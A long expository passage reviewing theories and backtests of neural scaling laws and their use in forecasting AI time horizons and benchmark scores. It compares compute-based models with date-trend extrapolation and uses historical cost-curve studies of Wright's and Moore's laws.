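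*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives a power law from geometry. It assumes that a network represents its inputs as points on a surface with d dimensions, far fewer than the raw data have. With N parameters, the network can divide this surface into about N regions, each with sides of length N^(−1/d). Inside each region, it approximates the true function with a flat piece. The error of a flat piece grows as the square of the region's side, and a squared-error loss squares it again, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). The same result holds for the loss used to train language models.

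Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training small networks to imitate random "teacher" networks whose input dimension they controlled, and the exponents matched well. The match was worse for language, where the observed exponent corresponds to a surface of about 53 dimensions but they measured at least 90. This is consistent with the theory, which strictly gives only a lower limit for the exponent. But with d = 90 the formula gives κ = 0.044, which means that halving the excess loss would take about 6 million times as many parameters, instead of the 9,000 times implied by the observed exponent. A forecaster who had trusted the formula would have badly underestimated the returns to scale. *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023) gives a simple example in which the measured exponent also departs from 4/d.

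*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to training data and distinguished four regimes. In two of them, one resource is held fixed while the other becomes very large. The loss then approaches a limit, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of training examples, or to 1/width, for the width of the network. Deriving this exponent of 1 requires assuming little more than smoothness, and experiments on many networks and datasets agreed with it. In the other two regimes, one resource is effectively unlimited, the other is the bottleneck, and the exponent is proportional to 1/d, as in Sharma and Kaplan's argument. Developers train real systems in conditions closer to these two regimes, where the evidence is weaker. The teacher experiments matched 4/d, but the relation between exponent and dimension was less clear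 on standard image datasets.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives a power law without using geometry. It assumes that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which the k-th quantum is needed to predict text falls as k^(−(κ+1)). A network that has learned the first n quanta still incurs extra loss on the rest, whose frequencies add up to something proportional to n^(−κ). If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, so the extra loss falls as N^(−κ).

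The same assumptions give an exponent for data if a network needs a fixed number of examples of a quantum to learn it. Of D training samples, about D × n^(−(κ+1)) involve the n-th quantum, so the number of quanta learned grows as D^(1/(κ+1)) and the loss falls as D^(−κ/(κ+1)).

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task from 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks went from failing to solving each subtask at a particular scale, but the total loss fell smoothly. They then measured a scaling exponent of κ = 0.083 on the six smallest language models in the Pythia family. The seventh and largest model broke the trend. This exponent implies that the frequencies of the quanta fall with a slope of −1.08. To check this, they grouped a small model's predictions by how training on each would change the model's parameters, and treated the groups as quanta. The group sizes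 fell with a slope of −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with their theory but would also be compatible with many others. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power-law frequencies that Michaud and colleagues assume, but in its account networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, counts at least three distinct explanations of scaling when one resource is the bottleneck. All of them produce a power law, so observing one doesn't favour any explanation over the others. But because several unrelated sets of assumptions lead to a power law, there is good reason to start with one when choosing a curve for training loss.

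A theory that predicted the exponent would deserve more credit. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no earlier theory could do this for modern language models trained on real text. Their theory covers the case in which the amount of data limits performance, and it starts from two properties of a body of text. The correlation between two tokens (words or pieces of words) weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−v). The uncertainty about the next token that more context could still remove also falls with the number n of preceding tokens already seen, as n^(−u).

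With P words of training data, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A network can therefore detect correlations only up to the distance n = P^(1/(2v)), where n^(−v) equals P^(−1/2). Putting that distance into the second property gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−u/(2v)). Neither u nor v comes from fitting the loss curve, although Cagnetta and colleagues needed trained networks to measure u. They found u to be 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of AI-written children's stories, and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles. The predicted exponents closely matched the loss curves of networks they trained on each dataset.

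That is the strongest result of this kind so far, but both datasets are tiny compared with those used in frontier training. The result also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context it can detect, which the researchers expect to fail for shallow networks. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) solves a toy case in which the network's width is the bottleneck, but describes first-principles explanations as limited even in simple settings.

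### From loss to benchmark scores

All of these derivations are about loss, but forecasters want benchmark scores or time horizons. In the quantization model, suppose κ is 0.083 and a benchmark tests a single skill, the 1,000th quantum. As a network grows from 900 quanta to 1,100, its score jumps from zero to 100%, while its excess loss falls by less than 2%. Its score on a benchmark that drew on quanta from throughout the list would rise gradually over the same range. The loss curve is the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't infer the benchmark curve from it.

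Michaud and colleagues suggest one could forecast a capability by estimating how often predicting the training text requires it. Nobody has a list of the quanta behind, say, repairing a large codebase, so this is hard to apply to the benchmarks forecasters care about.

Evidence from real benchmarks is mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a straight line in training loss, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a more encouraging result: when developers keep the training data the same, loss corresponds to capability even if they change the network's size, its design or its tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces). But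 developers of frontier systems change their data between releases and add further training after the initial training. A scaling law for loss is therefore a reason to expect some regular relation between compute and capability, but only weak evidence for any particular one.

A simple model of long tasks may link compute to time horizons. If a task consists of many steps and an AI system fails each one independently with a small probability f, its 50% horizon is about 0.693/f steps, or 69 steps when f is 1%. If f falls as a power law in compute, the horizon rises as a power law in compute. This makes a power law for horizons a reasonable guess, but the assumption about f is no better established than the conclusion.

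### A compute-based model of the time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues take that relation as the starting point of their model. They write the time horizon h as a function F of effective compute:

h = F(A × C)

where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. F can be any smooth function at this stage. Taking growth rates of both sides gives

growth of h = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

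As before, γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to compute, but here it could change as compute grows.

The second equation says where better algorithms come from. It is a standard economic model of ideas, with the compute used for experiments, E, as the only input to research:

growth of A = constant × E^λ / A^φ

The constant λ measures how much extra experiments help, and φ how much harder new ideas become to find as the algorithms improve. If E grows steadily, the growth of A settles down. When A grows too slowly, E^λ outruns A^φ and progress speeds up; when A grows too fast, progress slows. The two balance when φ times the growth of A equals λ times the growth of E, so that

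growth of A = (λ/φ) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues reckon that at recent growth rates half of any imbalance disappears within months. They then assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of all research compute, so C and E grow at the same rate. The result is

growth of h = γ × (1 + λ/φ) × growth of compute

Both horizons and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. A constant γ makes F a power law, and if it remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons.

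Their estimate of γ is about 0.454, which means that doubling compute without changing the algorithms multiplies the horizon by 1.37. They also cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/φ from other work on OpenAI. With these two values, the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. This fits OpenAI's record, in which the two have grown at nearly the same rate. The agreement is loose, since the 0.95 estimate comes from a version of the model that also includes researchers' labour.

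### What supports the compute model

The steady growth of 2019–2025 can't count as evidence for this model, because the derivation assumes it. Whitfill and colleagues looked for separate evidence in two families of AI systems, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Systems in the same family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so A is constant within a family. The logarithm of the horizon should then be linear in the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. They inferred most horizons from other benchmark scores. For Llama, they also measured horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

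The test used 30 data points. Whitfill and colleagues removed the average for each family on each benchmark, then fitted a single slope to the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906. The points levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, leaving the largest short of data. When they replaced each system's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss, R² rose to 0.949.

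This evidence meets the condition of independence, but it doesn't distinguish very well between models. Whitfill and colleagues say that it can't separate their model from others with a constant γ, and they don't consider it decisive. Almost any steadily rising relation looks fairly straight on logarithmic scales. A curve with γ declining as compute grows had an even better fit, with an R² of 0.972, though it has an extra constant. Under that curve, the compute slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues project delays week-long horizons by seven years instead of two.

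The value of γ is also uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues use it to estimate that algorithms have been improving 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

The assumption that matters most is that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do AI research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more compute. To see how, suppose instead that AI researchers are the only input and that their effective number rises in proportion to A. The second equation becomes

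growth of A = constant × A^(λ−φ)

If λ is greater than φ, every improvement makes the next one come faster, even if compute stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their model would stop working once this began.

They do consider human researchers in an appendix, using estimates for OpenAI that give labour about two-thirds of the weight in research. They calculate that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. With these figures, AI labour that grew in proportion to A wouldn't set off runaway growth, because 0.67 × 0.95 is 0.64, below the threshold of 1. But the figures are rough, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that better algorithms make each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper. A forecaster who thinks a software-only singularity is likely within the forecast period should lower the prior odds of the compute model.

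### When the compute model and the date trend diverge

Suppose horizons have been doubling every four months and a forecaster looks three years ahead. A date trend predicts nine more doublings whatever happens to compute. If compute growth halves, the compute model predicts only 4.5 doublings over the same period.

| Over the next three years | Date trend | Compute model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth continues | 512× | 512× |
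| Compute growth halves | 512× | 22.6× |

From a four-hour horizon, the higher figure gives 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work, and the lower one gives about 90 hours, a little over two weeks.

Past scores are weak evidence about which column to trust, because compute has rarely departed from its own trend. If compute growth had fallen 10% short for a year, the compute model would have predicted 2.7 doublings instead of 3, a difference of 23% in the horizon. That is smaller than the usual error in a measured horizon, which a METR note from January 2026 puts at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent systems. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If compute growth halved, the forecasts would take eight months to differ by a factor of two, and probably longer in practice, since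 developers take time to turn new compute into released systems.

Because the data do so little to separate the two models, the choice has to rest on theory, which favours the compute model. If γ stays constant and compute growth slows, horizons can keep growing at their old pace only if algorithmic progress speeds up by exactly enough to make up the shortfall. AI systems that speed up research might bring this about, but there is no particular reason to expect an exact match. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should therefore give the compute model a higher prior probability than an unchanged date trend, even though both fit the past. A forecaster who expects compute growth to continue has no such reason to prefer either model, because their forecasts are then the same.

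### The dispute over superexponential growth

Forecasters who extend a date trend also disagree about whether it is exponential or superexponential. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes a fixed percentage less than its predecessor. The time needed to reach a given horizon then depends heavily on that percentage:

| Reduction per doubling | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Unlimited horizon |
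|---|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 60 months | 120 months | Never |
| 2% | 55 months | 100 months | 300 months |
| 5% | 48 months | 77 months | 120 months |
| 10% | 39 months | 53 months | 60 months |

After four doublings, the 10% curve is only about three months ahead of the exponential, a gap that measurement error can easily hide. METR makes a similar point in its note about forecasts by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group's forecast date for the first AI system able to automate coding ranges from 2028 to 2050 depending on one parameter, which sets how superexponential the growth is, and METR says there is little data on that parameter.

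The AI Futures Project originally gave equal weight to exponential and superexponential growth in AI time horizons, mainly for two conceptual reasons. First, long projects depend on general skills such as planning, noticing mistakes and recovering from them. An AI system needs many new skills to progress from one-second tasks to one-day tasks, but once it can carry out a year-long project, it may need few more for a project of a hundred thousand years. Second, an AI system better than humans at everything should be able to complete tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches.

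One critic of this approach would give a superexponential fit to METR's original data a probability of no more than about 5%. The critic expects AI systems to speed up AI research eventually, and thinks time horizons may well grow superexponentially when they do. But the critic objects to extrapolating the acceleration already visible in the data, because its cause was probably temporary. Developers had just begun training AI systems to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and learns from its successes. Spending on this started low, so developers could raise it very quickly, but only until it became a large part of their total spending. Measures as complicated as the time horizon also fluctuate for many reasons, and with so few data points, a slight bend in the trend is not enough to justify adding a constant to the model.

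The critic also has a theoretical argument for exponential growth. An AI system practising tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so it should need about twice the compute to learn them. Exponential growth in compute would then produce exponential growth in horizons. This reasoning implies a γ of about 1, well above the 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, but any constant γ would still give exponential growth in horizons.

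The critic doubts that general skills make a project's length irrelevant. A project of ten million years is harder than ten projects of one million years, because somebody has to combine ten extremely intricate results. The critic compares the argument to predicting that chess programs would improve ever faster once they had mastered tactics, which didn't happen.

In their reply, the forecasters conceded that the measurements hardly distinguish the two shapes, and said they put weight on superexponential growth because of the conceptual case. They rejected the chess comparison because a program far above the best human may be nearing the limit of how well anyone can play, while the forecast is about AI systems just reaching the level of top humans. They still found it very hard to believe that going from one million years to ten million takes as much extra compute as going from one hour to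 ten.

The argument about infinite horizons depends on how the horizon is defined. METR's measure counts absolute success, and no complex system is perfectly reliable. If a longer task were just a chain of million-year tasks with independent failures, an AI system that completed 99% of million-year tasks would complete about 90% of ten-million-year tasks and half of those lasting 69 million years. Its horizon would be extremely long but finite. One of the forecasters accepted that this weakens the case for an infinite horizon. The AI Futures Project has argued that extremely long horizons would still lend some support to superexponential growth, but exponential growth could reach them too. Going from four hours to a million working years takes about 29 doublings, or 10 to 17 years at four to seven months each. Some failures also come from faulty or ambiguous tasks, and the same forecaster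 tentatively thought that the horizon would be infinite with a perfect set of tasks.

Much of the disagreement disappears when "superexponential" is split into two models. In one, the doubling time is already shrinking and will keep shrinking at the rate estimated from recent data. In the other, growth is exponential now and speeds up later. The second model predicts the same past scores as a plain exponential, so past data cannot change the odds between them. A forecaster could, without contradiction, give 5% to the first model, 60% to the second and 35% to the plain exponential.

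The conceptual argument that horizons must eventually explode supports the second model much better than the first, because it is compatible with decades of ordinary exponential growth. The AI Futures Project included a delayed version among its options but found it rather ad hoc, which is fair, since the argument doesn't determine when the change should come. The critic had the better case on the narrower question of fitting METR's early data.

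Progress in mathematics has since made the critic less sure of this argument. By one informal estimate, AI systems mastered problems that take a good human five seconds, one minute, ten minutes and 100 minutes at intervals of about a year, ending with the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. If that horizon then grew tenfold a year, it would not reach some 1,700 hours until 2028. Yet researchers reported an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions, in 2026. If horizons in mathematics really have grown faster than exponentially, that would count against the critic's theoretical argument. But one celebrated success is a biased sample, because a 50% horizon requires success on half of all comparable problems, including those that AI systems tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's capability scores for mathematics show no obvious acceleration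 over the period, so the question remains open.

### Continuation as a default

Some forecasters defend a trend without claiming to know its causes. The essayist Scott Alexander does so in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply to people who point out that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-shaped curve. He agrees, but objects to assuming that the flattening is about to start. In his examples, the United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected solar installations to stop accelerating, but both trends continued. Since he picked these cases because the forecasts failed, they don't show how often such forecasts fail. Airspeed records, another of his examples, did level off, at about 3,500 km/h.

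For a process that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The rule follows if the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's lifetime. A trend that has lasted T years then has this chance of lasting at least t more:

probability = T / (T + t)

If the current era of AI scaling began in 2019, T is about seven years, and the chance of a break within two years is 2/9, or 22%, which is the figure Alexander gives. He also writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but under this formula seven years is the median and the average is infinite. A version of the law with an average of seven more years would put the chance of a break within two years at 40%.

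The answer also depends on when the trend began. A forecaster who thinks it last changed in 2024, when progress seemed to speed up, would set T at two years and put the chance of another change within two years at 50%. The change could be in either direction, so Lindy's Law is as much a reason to doubt imminent superexponential growth as to doubt a plateau.

Alexander offers Lindy's Law as a default only for cases of real ignorance, and says that the best way to predict a trend is to understand the process behind it. He asks anyone who forecasts a plateau to either model its causes or explain why Lindy's Law doesn't apply. Whitfill and colleagues do the first by identifying a cause (slower growth in compute), an approximate date (2028) and the size of the effect. A forecaster who finds OpenAI's spending projections credible knows something specific about what drives the trend and shouldn't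 treat it as unexplained. Lindy's Law remains useful for the parts of the compute model that nobody can yet explain, such as how long γ will stay constant.

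## Historical backtests: forecasts made from earlier data

Researchers were testing time trends against causal explanations long before AI benchmark scores were plotted. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed what is now called Wright's law, that the cost of making aeroplanes falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Under a rival rule, which generalizes Moore's law for computer chips, costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law resembles a theory-based model, with production experience in place of compute, while Moore's law is a trend extrapolation. Researchers can use decades of cost records to backtest both on many technologies at once.

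### Wright's law against Moore's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected annual costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and solar panels. Each record covers 10 to 39 years. They picked a past year, fitted each law to the data before it, and predicted costs in the later recorded years, then repeated this from other starting years. They measured error as the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to actual cost, so a miss by a factor of two counted equally for cheap and expensive products.

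Nagy and colleagues tried six laws: Wright's law, Moore's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, a law in which cost depends on annual instead of cumulative production, and two combinations. One combination put Wright's and Moore's laws into a single equation. It contains both as special cases, so it always fits past costs at least as well as either, but its forecasts were so poor and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. They saw this as a sign of overfitting. When production and time rise together, the data barely determine how much of the fall in cost is due to each, and a few unusual years can change the split. A forecaster who put both compute and release date into one equation for AI benchmarks would risk the same problem.

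Of the remaining five laws, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The errors of Moore's law grew a little faster as forecasts went further ahead, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, concentrated on Moore's law and worked out how large its errors should be. They used data on 53 technologies and treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. A forecast starts from the latest cost and continues the average yearly change, estimated from m past changes. The expected squared error τ years ahead is then

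K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. Inside the brackets, τ comes from future shocks and τ²/m from the error in the estimated trend. The two are equal when τ = m. Beyond that point, most of the uncertainty is about the slope of the trend itself. For solar panels K is about 0.15, so a forecast made from five yearly changes typically misses by a factor of 2.3 after ten years. With 40 yearly changes, the factor would be 1.7.

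Farmer and Lafond found that the actual errors matched the theory well once they allowed each shock to carry over partly into the next year. They also found that a random walk forecasts more accurately than the fitted line Nagy and colleagues used, especially over short periods. A backtest therefore tests both a law and the method used to fit it.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) applied the random-walk approach to both laws for 51 technologies. Each forecast was based on only five yearly changes, to get as many forecasts as possible from short records. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, and in the vast majority of cases the two laws' forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law also had an advantage, because its forecasts used the true later production figures, while those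 from Moore's law used only past costs.

Some other comparisons have favored one law over the other. Lafond and colleagues mention a 2008 study by Alberth that found Wright's law vastly superior. They also mention work by Magee and colleagues (2016), which found that costs fell exponentially, as Moore's law predicts, even in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a 2021 comparison covering six energy technologies. Expert forecasts and those based on the two laws all tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred, so even the best of them would probably have been too pessimistic.

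All these results depend on which technologies have good records. Lafond and colleagues point out that their database comes from published experience curves and isn't a representative sample. Products whose costs never fell are probably underrepresented, which would make both laws look more reliable than they are.

### Why the two laws are so hard to separate

Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Wright's and Moore's laws coincide when cumulative production grows steadily. The compute and trend equations coincide under steady growth for the same reason. If cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −w, and cumulative production grows at a constant logarithmic rate r, the logarithm of cost falls by w × r each year. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, cumulative production of solar panels grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year and w was 0.380. Their product, 0.121, matches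 the rate at which the cost fell.

Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. This is partly because a running total smooths out booms and slumps. For beer, the standard deviation of the growth rate was 0.091 for annual production but 0.016 for cumulative production.

Lafond and colleagues derived how much a varied production history would help Wright's law, assuming that the law is true. In simplified notation, the expected squared error of its forecasts is

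σ² × (τ + (τ²/m) × R²/(r² + v))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, r and v are the average and variance of past growth in cumulative production, and R is average future growth. If growth is constant, v is zero, R equals r, and the formula is the same as for Moore's law. A larger v reduces the error, because variation in past growth makes it easier to estimate how cost responds to production.

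Beer and primary magnesium are the two extremes. In a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes, with future growth equal to past growth, variation in past production reduces the typical error by less than 1% for beer and by 24% for magnesium, whose production fluctuated widely. Training compute at the AI frontier has grown steadily, so in this respect it is more like beer.

The two laws would give very different forecasts if production growth changed. If the growth of cumulative solar production had halved, Wright's law would have predicted a 45% fall in cost over the next ten years, while Moore's law would still have predicted 70%. But Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell significantly in their database, so their backtests contain few cases that would reveal such a difference. The near-tie between the laws means that either is a reasonable guide while production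 keeps growing steadily. It is little evidence of which to trust when growth slows, as Whitfill and colleagues project it will for compute.

### Predicting larger AI systems from smaller ones

Most backtests of scaling laws hide the largest AI systems instead of the latest ones. The tester fits a curve to small systems and predicts how well bigger ones will do. This is harder than predicting results hidden at random. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, using 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. When they hid results at random, their best method explained more than 95% of the variation. The remaining data often included a very similar result, such as the same system's score on the same task with one more worked example in the prompt. When they hid entire families of systems and entire tasks together,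 the figure dropped to 86%.

Changing which data are held out for testing can also reverse the ranking of methods. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) compares ways of estimating a system's full benchmark score from a small share of the questions. In one test, the methods learned from weaker systems and then estimated the scores of the top 30%. Most did worse than a simple average over randomly chosen questions. The method that did best in this test was significantly worse than its rivals when the test systems resembled the training systems. These methods estimate current scores rather than future ones, but forecasters face the same shift when they use weaker systems to predict stronger ones.

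Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, argued that researchers should judge scaling laws by how well they extrapolate, rather than follow the usual practice of reporting the constants that best fit the data. In their main example, they trained an image classifier on increasing amounts of data and fitted a power law with a floor to its error rate. The curve that best fit the error rate for up to 500 million training images had an exponent of −0.24, but the curve that best predicted it beyond a billion images had an exponent of −0.40. With these exponents, doubling the data reduces the error above each curve's floor by 15% and 24% respectively. The two curves were still almost indistinguishable over the smaller range, because a different floor can largely compensate for a different exponent.

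They then compared four types of curve. In the table, e is the error of the AI system, x is the amount of training data, e₀ is the error from random guessing, and the remaining letters are constants. The last column gives the range of prediction errors on five translation tasks. For these tasks, they fitted the curves to results from at most 256 million sentence pairs and predicted the result for 512 million. A prediction error of 0.01 means the prediction was off by about 1%, and 0.26 means it was off by about 30%.

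| Type of curve | Equation | Extrapolation error |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | e = b × x^(−k) | 0.17–0.26 |
| Power law with a floor | e = f + b × x^(−k) | 0.013–0.056 |
| Shifted power law | e = b × (1/x + s)^k | 0.016–0.089 |
| S-shaped curve | (e − f)/(e₀ − e)^a = b × x^(−k) | 0.010–0.030 |

The S-shaped curve proposed by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did best on four of the five translation tasks and on more than 70% of 72 image tasks. It becomes the power law with a floor when its added constant, a, is 0, so it has the extra flexibility that ruined the combined law in the study by Nagy and colleagues. Here the constant helped. It describes a real effect, since a system given little data performs near chance before its error begins to follow a power law. But the curve did only slightly better than the power law with a floor on language modelling, and it tied with the shifted power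 law on BIG-bench tasks.

In most of these tests, curves were fitted to the lower half of the range of training dataset sizes and used to predict the upper half, so the forecasts covered only one doubling of data. A forecast of frontier AI systems several years ahead has to cover many doublings of compute.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), a summary of work by David Owen, tested predictions over a tenfold increase in compute, using data on 36 model sizes from 11 designs. The method adjusts compute for training loss, in the same way Whitfill and colleagues later did for Llama, and fits an S-shaped curve relating this "scaled compute" to benchmark scores. When Epoch AI held out the systems at the high end and predicted their scores from the rest, its predictions of overall scores on a benchmark were off by an average of six percentage points.

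Individual tasks were less predictable than averages over many tasks, which smooth out sudden jumps on particular ones. More than half of the tasks had errors below 10%, but some, particularly multiple-choice tasks, had far larger errors. Predictions were also poor when all the systems in the fit scored badly, because their scores showed little sign of the coming rise.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, addressed this last problem by making the benchmark easier in steps. They gave each AI system part of a worked solution, either its opening portion or the full text with some words masked. Even small systems then got some questions right. In a third version, a stronger system that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each word. They wanted a curve that both fitted the data and extrapolated well. The one they chose depends on scale and on the amount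 of help:

accuracy = the larger of F and L + (A − L)/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

C is the logarithm of compute or parameter count, H is the amount of help, and the other letters are constants. F is the level where weak systems' scores stay flat, and A is the ceiling. Help and scale are terms in the same sum, so extra help moves a small system along the curve just as more compute would. To predict a large system's score on the original benchmark, the forecaster fits the curve to small systems at every level of help and then sets H to zero.

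In one case, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted only the two smallest systems in the Qwen2.5 family and predicted the score of a much larger one on a set of competition mathematics problems. The larger system scored 12%. An ordinary S-shaped curve predicted nearly 100%, because both small systems had scored close to zero and almost any curve fitted them. The average of the two hint-based forecasts was off by three points. This average was more accurate than the ordinary curve for the largest system in 17 of 19 comparisons, and its median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the curve.

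The main comparisons favour hints because they leave out cases where every system in a family already scored above zero without help, which is where an ordinary curve would have had the most data to fit. The method also needs reliable worked solutions, which are harder to find for frontier problems. Its results depended partly on random variation between training runs. On Delphi, a series of systems trained in the same way at different scales, the version of the method that used help from a stronger system had an average error of 3.3 points, but this rose to 10.2 with only one training run at each of the original amounts of compute.

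A good record of extrapolation also doesn't rule out a reversal at larger scales. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, describes "scaling law crossover", in which a training technique that works better at small scales does worse at large ones. In an invented example, one technique starts with a loss 10% lower than another's, but its loss falls as compute^(−0.05) while the other's falls as compute^(−0.06). The first technique has the lower loss until compute has grown about 38,000-fold. In a backtest covering a 10,000-fold increase, forecasts for both techniques would be correct if their exponents were estimated exactly, but choosing the technique with the lower loss in that range would be a mistake for systems beyond the crossover. Xiao asks how researchers can compare methods at a scale where only one training run is feasible.

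### Predicting later AI systems from earlier ones

Hiding systems by release date comes closer to the forecaster's situation, since later systems may use methods that didn't exist before. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) does this by year and by month, predicting each period's benchmark performance from evaluations in earlier periods. Compared with averaging all past results, repeating the latest result reduced the average error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones. A trend extrapolation or compute model should at least predict better than repeating the latest result, although this is easy when scores are rising quickly.

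Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of compute and release date as predictors. They used 38 AI systems from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks, which covered following instructions, competition mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and reasoning. They divided the systems by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group to predict the second, then to the oldest two to predict the third, and then to the oldest three to predict the newest.

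Pimpale and colleagues tried six methods. Two use an S-shaped curve to predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability from compute or date, then an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from that measure. One such measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two systems' answers and choose the one they prefer. The other is the first principal component, a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between systems as possible. The researchers recalculated this component for each test, using only the data available by then and leaving out the benchmark they wanted to predict.

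Compute here means scaled compute, adjusted as in Epoch AI's work. It covers only initial training, not later fine-tuning or the computation a system uses to reason about its answers.

The table shows root-mean-square errors for frontier systems. Benchmark scores run from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.1 is 10 percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Compute as input | Release date as input |
|---|---|---|
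| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Pimpale and colleagues conclude that release date outperforms compute overall. But when they ran a simpler test on all the systems, predicting benchmark scores from a single quantity, compute had a lower error than date (0.102 against 0.146). The first principal component had an error of 0.068 and the Elo rating 0.080.

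The two tests use different AI systems, which probably explains much of the reversal. Developers release small and large systems at the same time, so release date poorly predicts how good a randomly chosen system will be, while compute distinguishes the small from the large. Most small systems drop out at the frontier, which gives date an advantage because it tracks both growing compute and improving methods. The compute equation in this study has no separate term for algorithmic efficiency, so it is only part of the theory-based model described earlier. Its results can't count against a version that includes algorithmic improvements.

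The evidence for date is also weaker than the table suggests. Compute was slightly ahead when no intermediate measure was used. Across the three rows, date leads by a total of 0.119, but 0.102 of that comes from the Elo row. Predicting Elo ratings from compute did much worse than using compute directly, so something went badly wrong when Pimpale and colleagues made those predictions. It would be risky to draw a general lesson from this one failure.

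These figures have no error bars, and there are few frontier systems to calculate them from. Each group contains nine or ten systems, only some of them at the frontier, and Pimpale and colleagues skipped any group that had none. As a rough guide, a root-mean-square error based on ten independent errors has a standard error of about 22% of its value, or 0.023 for the figure of 0.105. That equals the gap between compute and date in the last row. Comparing the two methods' errors system by system could give a more precise answer. But scores on the six benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so they don't provide six independent tests.

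Pimpale and colleagues define the frontier separately for each input. With date as the input, a system is on the frontier if no earlier system scored higher. With compute, it is on the frontier if no system trained with less compute scored higher. A system that held the record when it came out therefore stays on the date frontier, but leaves the compute frontier once a system trained with less compute outscores it. If Pimpale and colleagues scored each method on its own frontier, as their description suggests, the two columns of the table cover partly different AI systems.

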